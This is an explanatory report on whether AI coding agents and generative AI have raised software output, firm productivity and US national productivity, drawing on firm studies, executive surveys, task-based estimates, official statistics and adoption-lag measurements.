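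Chen and Stratton estimate AI's effect by comparing firms that adopted it at different times. If one firm adopts agents in June and a similar firm waits until December, the second firm's change in output between those dates indicates how the first firm's output would have changed without agents. The method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time firms spend on security checks, legal approval and small pilots varies for reasons unrelated to their growth. The assumption could still fail if, for example, well-run firms approve tools sooner and also improve faster.

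| Outcome | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed issues | No significant change | No significant change |

A team can mark an issue as complete only once the code is in use, so completed issues are much closer to finished software than pull requests. The estimated effects of agents on completed issues were slightly positive, but they rule out a rise of more than 12%. Results were similar for epics, the larger units that represent a whole feature or project.

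A flat count of issues could hide a gain if each issue had become bigger. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

They also measured total employment from LinkedIn profiles and found no significant change after firms adopted agents. The estimate rules out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

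### What happened during review

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing gain to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests for which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to 25%, though pull requests were no larger than before.

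These figures account for most of the lost gain. Suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers asked for changes to 13 and accepted 87 without changes. With agents, the firm opens 123, and reviewers ask for changes to about 31 and accept about 92 without changes. The number of pull requests has risen by 23%, but the number accepted without changes has risen by only 6%.

Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer who could produce commits quickly, but only one senior engineer was allowed to approve changes to the project, and that person could review the junior's work only about once a week. Coding even faster would not have helped the junior engineer.

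Requested changes may have risen because agents write worse first drafts, as Chen and Stratton's model allows, or because firms have become stricter. The same junior engineer said the company had begun requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code after AI-written commits caused outages. Where such a rule applies, some of the delay comes from policy, and the firm could relax the rule once it trusted the tools.

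### Why the two studies give such different numbers

Both studies find that a large part of the gain disappears before the software is finished, but the sizes differ a great deal.

| | Demirer and colleagues (sync agents) | Chen and Stratton (coding agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Individual developers | Whole firms |
| Code studied | Public projects on GitHub | Mostly firms' own software |
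| Period | Adoption from February to December 2025, results up to March 2026 | January 2021 to March 2026 |
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Finished output | Releases: +20% | Completed issues: no significant rise, at most 12% |

Much of the gap in pull requests could arise because a firm counts as an adopter even if most of its engineers ignore the tool. If a third of a firm's engineers used agents and each opened 70% more pull requests, the firm's total would rise by 23%. If the same third produced all of a firm's 30% gain in lines of code, their own output would have risen by only 90%, so incomplete take-up cannot explain the gap in lines. Averaging percentages over individuals probably explains more of it. A developer who wrote 50 lines a week and now has an agent generate 2,000 has a gain of 3,900%, which pulls up the average without adding much to the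 total.

The two studies also differ on where the main loss occurs. On GitHub, most of the gain disappears before a pull request is opened. In the firms, pull requests increase nearly as much as lines of code, and the main loss comes afterwards. Employees usually open a pull request because someone wants the change, whereas people with private projects can generate thousands of lines and abandon them.

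The two results are closer when both are measured against the rise in pull requests. On GitHub, the rise in releases was about a third as large as the rise in pull requests. At the firms, the rise in completed issues was at most about half as large. These ratios still don't measure quite the same thing, because an issue is usually one task, while a release can contain anything from one small fix to fifty new features.

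### What changed by August 2026

Both data sets end in March 2026. EconoTimes reported that by September, agents' share of pull requests on GitHub had more than doubled. So the studies could have missed a gain that came with newer models and heavier use.

Chen and Stratton's revision of 14 November extends their data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*).

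| Effect of coding agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed issues | No significant rise, at most 12% | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for completed issues is above the earlier version's range. Finished output seems to have begun to rise, but the set of firms also changed, so better agents may not be the only reason. The rise in issues is still less than 40% of the rise in pull requests.

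The time from submitting a pull request to getting approval rose by 56.1%. Code waited 59.9% longer before a reviewer looked at it, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Firms had responded by putting an estimated 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review, but this was evidently not enough to clear the queue. Hiring may not clear it quickly either, because people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, and new employees need time to learn the code.

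Evidence from automated tests supports the same conclusion. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in the newsletter of the testing company CircleCI, analysed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026 that build and test code. Oversized changes and broken builds had been common earlier in the year. By August, the success rate for the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. Yet most teams were not delivering software faster. The number of runs on unfinished branches on a typical day had grown by 40% since the first quarter, which suggests that teams were starting more work than they could finish. CircleCI sells tools for this problem, but its data are recent and extensive.

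### Gains that the counts could miss

Counts of releases and completed issues don't measure software quality. If developers use the time they save to test more thoroughly or repair old code, users may benefit even if the counts stay flat. Jellyfish suggests this as one reason an early version of Chen and Stratton's study found no increase in finished features. It also suggests that cautious firms had mostly given AI low-risk work such as maintenance.

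There is some evidence of such a shift. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agents. Those with agents wrote 76.8% longer pull request descriptions and tested their code somewhat more, while their own coding effort stayed about the same. It is hard to say how much this benefits users, because an agent can write a long description in seconds and longer descriptions are not always clearer.

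Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton's revision found no significant change in bug reports per developer. This is some evidence against a large improvement in quality and, at least at firms that review as carefully as these, against a large fall. Woodruff suspects that firms which pay to analyse their engineers' work are more disciplined than most. A count of reports also does not distinguish a misspelled button from an outage that stops every customer from paying.

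Awan's results on review conflict with Chen and Stratton's. In the open-source repositories, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in the repositories without agents, so Awan attributes it to a wider change in how developers work. But a repository with no visible agents may still contain a lot of undeclared AI code, so AI could be part of that change. Extra code may put pressure on review in both studies' settings, causing queues in firms that require approval and lighter checks in projects run by volunteers.

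Most of the code in Chen and Stratton's data is private, so internal software is a smaller gap than it may seem. Demirer and colleagues checked how much their own study misses by looking only at public projects. They could identify only 24.2% of the people who used GitHub's asynchronous agent in November 2025, but 72.9% of the identified users' activity with the agent was public. The estimates may therefore describe the developers in the sample fairly well but may not hold for the majority who work only in private.

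### Reorganising around the reviewers

Firms may also need more time to change how they work. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Mert Demirer says that firms still use workflows designed before AI. He recommends making teams smaller, so they need less coordination, and moving people to the end of the process, where they merge, release and maintain software.

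*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a theoretical paper by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), suggests that the gains from such changes could arrive suddenly. It models production as a sequence of steps, with the firm choosing which to hand to AI. A data scientist, for example, could have AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then check only the report. Chaining neighbouring steps in this way removes the human checks between them, but a longer chain is more likely to fail somewhere. While models are unreliable, firms keep people checking the intermediate steps, and each improvement in the models helps only a little. Once models are reliable enough, firms benefit from removing several checks at once and redesigning jobs accordingly, and output can jump.

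In software, the obvious check to remove is the review of each pull request. The paper finds that AI tends to take over adjacent steps, as the theory predicts, but that doesn't show how close software firms are to such a jump. A firm is more likely to add a check than to remove one if its AI-written commits have just caused an outage.

Chen and Stratton's revision simulates how the speed of review affects output. According to Woodruff, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current speed. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to more than four times its present level. These are model projections, and AI could change a lot in five years, but the difference between them is much larger than any effect the study has measured so far.

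### AI reviewers

AI reviewers could ease the bottleneck by finding errors before a person looks at the code. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August version had used AI review tools by March 2026, but that these tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of review comments. According to Woodruff, people still did most of the reviewing in the data up to August.

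A more recent survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe suggests heavier use (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). In it, 47% said their organisation relies on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote. Even so, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as well as those written by people, and 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

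CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in finding a shortage of reviewers. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, offers a plausible explanation for such a shortage. Product managers used to reject many ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that almost anyone can turn an idea into code, reviewers often have to decide whether the result is worth having. People would still have to make that decision if an AI tool found the bugs.

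None of this evidence shows that AI review has yet increased the amount of finished software. A randomised trial could test this by giving AI reviewers to some teams and not others, then comparing completed issues. Approval times alone would not be enough because, as Woodruff points out, they fall just as much when a manager lets one model approve another's work without anyone reading it as when better tools help a reviewer understand a change sooner. To distinguish these cases, a trial would also have to track outages and reversed changes for several months after the code went live.

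## Looking for the gain in company results and national output

Sales and national output reflect the value of finished software better than the number of releases does, but they also depend on interest rates, hiring and many other things. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers either ask executives to estimate it or add up the savings on individual tasks across the economy.

### What executives report

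Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. More than 90% saw no effect on employment. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

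They expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity 1.4% higher, output 0.8% higher and employment 0.7% lower. So about half of the expected productivity gain comes from producing more and half from employing fewer people. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, conducted at about the same time. On average, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a further 3.0% in 2026.

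The two surveys can both be right. If 89% of firms gained nothing and the other 11% gained about 16% each, the average gain would still be 1.8%. But 16% is a very large gain for so many firms, and the difference in questions probably matters more. Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about output per worker. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated a second productivity figure from those answers. *AI, productivity, and work*, a summary by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, reports that this implied gain was about 0.6% in 2025, with about 1.8% expected for 2026. This second figure is closer in definition to sales per employee, and it would average 0.6% if 11% of firms gained only 5.5% each and the rest gained nothing.

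The samples differ too. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed only US firms, and their basic averages count all responding firms equally, without weighting them to match the economy.

Executives report three times the gain that their own revenue and employment figures imply, and the reason is unclear. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue arrives late and that some of the benefit is better quality, which customers may not yet pay for. Competition could also push prices down, so that a firm produces more per worker without earning more. Or the executives may overestimate AI's benefit, as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did. If revenue is only late, repeat surveys should eventually show the implied gain for 2025 adopters catching up with the reported one.

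A firm can also gain more from AI than it adds to the economy. In this survey, gains were linked mainly to new or better products and to reaching customers more effectively, and less to cutting costs. An insurer that uses AI to win customers from a rival raises its own revenue per employee but may leave the industry's total revenue unchanged.

Other evidence from companies is thinner. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, which a British technology company commissioned, reports that only 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that executives increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity with investors, although investors may reward such talk.

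In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni finds a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity in Europe from 2021 to 2025. The link is strongest for image recognition and process automation, so it provides little evidence about chatbots. Higher productivity could also lead firms to adopt AI, since Yotzov and colleagues find that firms that are already more productive are more likely to use it.

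### Adding up savings on tasks

The second approach starts from experiments on single tasks. If an activity makes up a share s of the economy's total costs, and AI cuts the cost of that activity by a fraction c, total factor productivity rises by approximately

s × c

Suppose that writing business letters takes 1% of all the labour and equipment in an economy, and AI makes it 30% cheaper. This frees 0.3% of the economy's resources (1% × 30%) for other work, so the same inputs can produce about 0.3% more. If AI makes several activities cheaper, the gains from each add up.

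The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this method for the best-known estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He started from the 19.9% of tasks that earlier research had judged AI could affect. Many of these would cost more to automate than they save, so he assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23% of them within ten years:

19.9% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks

For the saving, he averaged an experiment on professional writing, where ChatGPT cut the time by about 40%, and one on customer support, where an AI assistant raised output per hour by 14%. The average is 27%. This applies only to labour, which accounts for roughly 53% of the cost of the tasks, so the saving on total costs is about 14.4%. The gain in total factor productivity is then

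4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

This is less than 0.07% a year, far too little to notice in national statistics. The April 2024 working paper gave a slightly higher figure, 0.71%, but reduced it to 0.55% because AI will probably help less with tasks that are hard to learn.

The method gives a good approximation for small changes, but it leaves out several effects of larger ones. It does not count new products or faster scientific research. It treats each activity's share of the economy as fixed, although people may buy much more of something that becomes cheap. It also ignores bottlenecks, which, unlike these other effects, would reduce the gain.

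### Which assumption drives the higher estimates

Other economists have used much the same method and reached far higher figures. Baslandze and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put the gain at 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Aghion and Bunel also estimated a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year by comparing AI with past technological revolutions. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, estimates that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade.

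| Estimate | Points of growth a year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.07–1.24 | 0.7–13% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past revolutions | 0.8–1.3 | 8–14% |
| Merali | About 1.8 | About 20% |

Most of the gap must come from the share of tasks AI affects. If AI affects only 4.6% of the economy, the formula cannot give a gain above 4.6%, even if AI cuts the cost of those tasks to zero. A gain of 13% requires AI to affect a much larger share of the economy.

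Newer experiments alone would hardly change Acemoglu's result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity by 15% to 30% in real workplaces and 20% to 60% in controlled studies. The table shows how his result changes if these gains replace his 27%, or if the share of tasks grows instead.

| Share of tasks | Saving on labour | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
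| 4.6% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 4.6% | 27% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% |
| 4.6% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 19.9% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 27% | 7.2% |

Merali also changes the other input, the gain per task. He randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Better work earned a bonus, so earnings per minute reflected both speed and quality. AI raised them by 146%. This gain would add only about 3.6% to national productivity if it applied to Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, but about 15% if it applied to all exposed tasks (19.9% of the total). Merali assumes that models will keep improving and stay cheap to run. Low running costs would remove much of the reason to exclude the other exposed tasks.

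These calculations exaggerate the effect by treating a 146% increase in output as a 146% saving. Someone who produces 2.46 times as much per minute needs 59% less time for the same work. Using a 59% saving lowers the estimated gain from all exposed tasks from about 15% to about 6%. The 15% figure could still be right if people wanted much more of the work once it became cheaper.

The tasks lasted only about 26 minutes on average, and Merali found much smaller gains where participants had to use several software tools. He also found that better models produced better work on their own, but the quality of work by people using them hardly changed. If the same happens in ordinary jobs, a firm that keeps people in charge of the final version may miss much of the benefit of better models.

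Data on actual use can replace the guess about the share of tasks. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, from February 2026, reports that the share of US working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. It estimates that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year. The 1.6-point rise in hours would produce about that much growth if AI makes those hours 15% to 30% more productive. The Economist calls the estimate almost certainly too generous, because workers may not spend all the time they save on productive work.

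By this measure, AI has already spread further than Acemoglu assumed it would in ten years. If AI brought the savings he assumed in 5.7% of hours, total factor productivity would be 0.8% higher (5.7% × 14.4%), more than his estimate for the whole decade. But an hour that involves AI may include only a single question to a chatbot, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. According to a later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but that their adoption in production remained slow.

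### How much software can add

The same method can show how much speeding up software development could add to national output. US employers pay very roughly $600 billion a year in wages for coding-related work, or about 1.8% of gross domestic product (GDP). This share is based on a GDP of about $34 trillion, because *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) equates $840 billion with about 2½% of US output.

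| Gain in finished software | Value a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $72 billion | 0.2% |
| 30% | $180 billion | 0.5% |

The 12% is the largest increase in completed issues consistent with Chen and Stratton's first data, and the 30% is the cumulative rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub. Using the 1,628% increase in lines of code instead would give an absurd result of $9.8 trillion, more than a quarter of US output.

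The figures in the table are one-time increases in the level of output. If the gain built up over the four years since autocomplete became common, it added between 0.05 and 0.13 percentage points a year to growth.

The calculation assumes that wages reflect the value of the work, that the gain applies to everyone in coding-related jobs, and that the additional software is worth as much as the old. The last assumption is doubtful, because total use of new apps did not rise when their number did. The tools are also expensive. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the 12% gain is worth, although many of its customers are outside the US or use Claude for other work.

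But the calculation leaves out the benefits to people who use the software. A better claims system raises productivity in insurance, and that gain could easily exceed the value of the programmers' time. Even so, software is too small a part of the economy to produce a visible boom unless its effects spread to other industries.

### The official figures

US labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. Output grew while hours worked stayed the same. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%.

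| Period | Average growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% a year |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% a year |

Recent growth is fast compared with the 2010s but close to the average since 1947. Whether there is any unusual growth for AI to explain therefore depends largely on which period is used for comparison.

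The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and by 2.1% over the year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). A month later, better data on output led it to raise the estimated level of productivity by about 0.3%, more than the entire effect of a 12% gain in software. A real AI effect of that size could therefore be impossible to find in the first estimates.

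### Whether AI explains the pickup

Productivity began to grow faster before companies had tools such as ChatGPT. For this reason, Federal Reserve staff conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the faster growth mostly has other causes. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

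In 2025 the economy grew by 2.2% while employment grew by only 0.1%, which could mean that AI was doing work that firms would once have hired people to do. But The Economist points out that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950. It also notes that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and that temporary employment has fallen sharply.

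Average productivity can rise without anyone becoming more productive if less productive workers leave. Suppose that 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten each produce $40, an average of $94. If five of the ten leave, the average rises to about $97, a gain of 3%.

Investment and the business cycle explain more of the pickup. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a San Francisco Fed report, Li (2026) breaks down growth in labour productivity, which averaged 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. More equipment per worker and heavier use of existing staff and machines contributed 1.3 percentage points, nearly twice as much as between 2005 and 2022. Total factor productivity contributed 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 in the earlier period and about 2 during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004. The remaining 0.5 points should reflect changes in the workforce's skills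 and experience.

Labour productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than it did from 2005 to 2022, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Some of the investment went into AI, so AI may also have contributed through added equipment. Growth from added equipment continues only as long as firms keep adding more.

If AI is raising productivity in the firms that use it, the industries with the most users should have improved most. Li compared each industry's contribution to growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution between 2006 and 2019. Among industries with high adoption, professional services contributed more than before, but the contributions of information, finance and education did not grow faster. The comparison is crude, because industries differ in many other ways and the data end before the heavy use of agents in 2026.

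Building data centres has raised GDP by less than its cost suggests. Furman simulated the effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He assumes that the US imports about three quarters of this investment, and imports do not add to US output. The effect was about 0.6% when he included the rise in share prices, which makes households wealthier and more willing to spend.

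The Economist cites an earlier estimate by Furman that data centres and related investment produced roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Imports probably explain much of the apparent conflict with his later result, because investment spending includes foreign equipment that the national accounts subtract elsewhere.

Such spending can raise measured productivity for a while if firms meet the extra demand without hiring. This effect comes from building AI and would fade if construction slowed. Furman's simulation leaves out any benefit from using AI. He sees signs of such a benefit, but describes them as small and debatable. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports his estimate that AI has contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019. Productivity is now about 5.4% higher than it would be if it had kept growing at the previous business cycle's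 rate of 1.5% a year, so on his estimate AI accounts for about a tenth of the difference. The same article quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who calculates that total factor productivity fell in early 2026.

Nobody can yet say whether faster growth will last. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow growth. Using data to the end of 2025, it estimates the chance that a fast period had begun at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. But the model's results would also have been unclear in 1997, when a boom was already under way, so weak signals in the first years are poor evidence that no boom is coming.

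The evidence so far fits a small contribution from AI better than a large one or none. The third quarter of 2026 may be the start of a larger contribution, but one strong quarter could equally come from ordinary swings in demand.

### The productivity J-curve

The official figures could also be low because of the productivity J-curve. It arises because the accounts treat a new machine as an investment and part of the economy's output, but staff time spent reorganising only as a cost.

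Suppose the insurer has 100 staff, who each settle 1,000 claims a year. It takes ten of them off claims for two years to rebuild its processes around AI. The others become 5% more productive in the second year, and after the rebuild everyone is 15% more productive than at the start.

| | Staff on claims | Claims settled | Measured productivity | Productivity including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
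| Before | 100 | 100,000 | – | – |
| Year 1 | 90 | 90,000 | −10% | 0% |
| Year 2 | 90 | 94,500 | −5.5% | +4.5% |
| Year 3 | 100 | 115,000 | +15% | +15% |

The last column values each of the ten staff at the 1,000 claims they could have settled instead. The statistics show a loss in the first year when there was none, and growth of 22% in the third year when the true figure was 10%.

For the economy as a whole, the J-curve hides growth only while firms keep raising the share of working hours they spend on reorganisation. If that share stays the same every year, the measured level stays too low but its growth is about right. For the J-curve to hide half a percentage point of growth in one year, US firms would have to move an additional 0.5% of all working hours to reorganisation. The US private sector has about 135 million employees, so that equals nearly 700,000 people working full time.

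This seems high for the typical adopter. In the Census supplement, 64% of firms that used AI had changed nothing in their business to use it. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of the AI spending that Baslandze and colleagues recorded in smaller firms and 54% in large ones. A subscription counts as a running cost, but it usually buys a month of use and builds nothing lasting, so of the three, only training belongs to the J-curve.

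Furman thinks some firms are on the downward part of the J-curve because they have hired many people to find uses for AI and have not yet succeeded. He thinks most firms do not use AI on any significant scale, and guesses that perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If he is right, the national figure is low mainly because so few firms have begun, and the J-curve explains only part of the gap.

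The J-curve is also too convenient an explanation to accept without testing, because a technology that will produce gains later can look the same in its first years as one that never will. To tell them apart, researchers have to check whether early adopters later overtake similar firms.

### Evidence from US factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the gain in Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses in 2017 and 2021. It studies AI used in production, such as machine vision that inspects finished goods for defects.

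Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in an index of AI use was associated with productivity 1.33 percentage points lower, after controls for size, age, equipment and other technology. This comparison probably understates the harm, because the factories that expect the most from AI are likely to adopt it first. To correct for this, McElheran and colleagues used differences in AI use associated with whether a factory reported a shortage of AI skills. The estimated loss then grew to about 60 percentage points.

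That figure applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on the supply of skills, and it assumes that a skills shortage affects productivity only through AI. This assumption may not hold, because a factory that struggles to find AI specialists may have other problems with its workforce. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since a comparison of the same factories over time also shows a loss between 2012 and 2017.

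Between 2017 and 2021, factories that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster in revenue, labour productivity and employment than other factories. This fits the J-curve, but the comparison covers only businesses that survived. If some adopters failed because of the early losses, the average for the survivors overstates the gain from AI.

McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses mainly to real disruption, and less to investment missing from the accounts. Adopters had more half-finished goods waiting between production steps, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older businesses suffered most. Many tracked targets and performance less carefully than before, which accounts for about a third of their loss. In the insurer example, this would be like the ten staff rebuilding the process badly and slowing down the other 90.

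If the dip is only an accounting error, firms have already built something valuable that will eventually show up in the statistics. But if the disruption is real, firms lose output that some may never recover.

The results may not carry over to generative AI. A new inspection system can interrupt a production line, while a clerk can start using a chatbot without anyone else changing how they work. Most firms today are reorganising less than the factories in the study did, which suggests a shallower dip and perhaps a smaller gain later. A company that rebuilds its claims department around agents is more like those factories. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years.

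### What the national accounts miss

National accounts mostly value goods and services at the price buyers pay, so they largely leave out what people gain from free AI services. Suppose someone writes a simple contract with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500. The person is better off, but measured spending falls by $500 until they spend the money on something else. Such benefits could be large for households, but they explain little of the missing gain in business productivity because most of them arise outside firms.

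To calculate real output, statisticians have to decide how much of a price increase is inflation and how much reflects a better product. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because developers have added AI features. If a program costs 10% more because it has become 10% more useful, real output has risen by 10%, but statisticians who treat the whole increase as inflation will record no growth. They can also overstate output if a firm replaces its support staff with a worse chatbot, charges the same price, and they miss the drop in quality.

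Work that AI does inside firms is even harder to count. When the insurer's clerks write clearer letters, the accounts show an increase only if the insurer then sells more insurance, raises its prices or cuts its costs. Statisticians count software that a firm writes for its own use as investment, but they value it largely by what it cost to make, which is mainly programmers' pay. A team that uses AI to build twice as much software for the same wages may therefore appear to have produced little more than before.

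Gaps in the national accounts matter especially for AI because much of the code that agents write is never sold. But the accounts missed free services, better quality and internal software long before generative AI. These omissions can hide a rise in productivity growth only if the omitted value has recently grown much faster than measured output. That is plausible for internal software in 2026, when agents are writing far more code than a year ago. If the code is useful, some of its value should later appear in the accounts as lower costs or higher sales at the firms that use it.

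## Working out how long the lag is and what causes it

The length of task that AI models can complete grows about sevenfold a year, while the share of US firms using AI grew only from 17.3% to 25.0% in the year to November 2026. These growth rates don't show that adoption is falling further behind, because they aren't comparable. Task length has no limit, but the share of firms can't exceed 100%, so it will stop growing once every firm uses AI, however good the models become.

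### Why growth rates mislead

On the S-shaped adoption curve, the adoption rate Y grows at a rate of

b × (1 − Y/K)

Here K is the ceiling, b is the speed of the spread, and the bracket is the share of the market that has not yet adopted. Suppose K is 100% and b is 1 a year. Adoption grows at a rate of 95% a year when 5% of firms have adopted, 50% when half have, and 10% when nine in ten have. The growth rate falls by almost nine tenths even though no new obstacle has appeared.

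Comparing growth rates can even rank adopters in the wrong order. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, while only about 5% of commits in widely used open-source packages had a marker of AI use. But the packages' share grew 11-fold in the 11 months to July 2026, a period in which task length, at its usual pace, grew about sixfold. Claude's share at Anthropic grew only about 1.6-fold in roughly seven months, while task length tripled. Judged by growth rates alone, adoption was outpacing capability in the packages and lagging behind it at Anthropic.

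Researchers can remove the effect of the ceiling, K, by tracking Y / (K − Y), the ratio of current to future adopters, which grows at the constant rate b. But this requires knowing K, which is very hard to estimate from early figures.

### Measuring the lag in time

Economists who compare countries have a similar problem, because they can't compare telephones with kilowatt-hours. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) converts every difference into years by measuring how long ago the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. For example, Fink and colleagues note that Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the US had in 1980, a lag of 14 years. The method also works for income. China's income per person in 2000 matched that of the US in 1894, a lag of 106 years.

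Sometimes the method gives only a lower bound. China's income in 1970 was below US income in 1820, the first year in the US data, so Comin and colleagues can conclude only that China was more than 150 years behind. A lag can also be negative. In 2000, people in 28 of 145 countries used mobile phones more than Americans did.

The lag is the time between the release of an AI capability and the date when a given group reaches a given level of use. Its length depends on which release, group and level of use are chosen.

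### Coding agents since February 2025

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. The table gives the number of months from that release to each later measurement of AI's share of code.

| Code covered | AI's share | Date | Months since the preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines at Anthropic | About half | About October 2025 | 8 |
| Merged lines at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | 15 |
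| Pull requests on GitHub | 17% | March 2026 | 13 |
| Pull requests on GitHub | Over 40% | September 2026 | 19 |
| Pull requests in a million open-source repositories | 10% | May 2026 | 15 |
| Commits in widely used open-source packages | About 5% | July 2026 | 17 |

The measured lag depends on where adoption is measured and what share is chosen as the threshold. After 15 months, Claude wrote more than four fifths of the code at Anthropic, while agents co-authored a tenth of pull requests in a million open-source repositories. Agents took 13 months to start 17% of GitHub's pull requests and at most another six to pass 40%. In March 2026, anyone using a 40% threshold could have reported only that the lag was at least 13 months.

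These are the dates when someone measured the share, which may have reached that level earlier. The packages' marked share was already between 4.6% and 5.3% in March, so it took about 13 months to reach 5% and then barely changed over the next four months. Its lag to 40% is more than 17 months, but the full length is unknown.

The method of Comin and colleagues also gives a rough estimate of how far GitHub lags behind Anthropic. Claude's share at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before the preview to about half by October 2025. If GitHub's share in September 2026 was below one half, Claude's share at Anthropic passed that level between those two dates, which puts GitHub 11 to 19 months behind. This estimate could be off by some months because it treats lines and pull requests as the same unit.

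The measured lag depends even more on the starting date. The next table repeats three of the measurements, changing only the release from which the lag is counted.

| Clock starts with | Over 80% at Anthropic | Over 40% on GitHub | About 5% in the packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, June 2022 | 47 months | 51 months | 49 months |
| Claude Code preview, February 2025 | 15 months | 19 months | 17 months |
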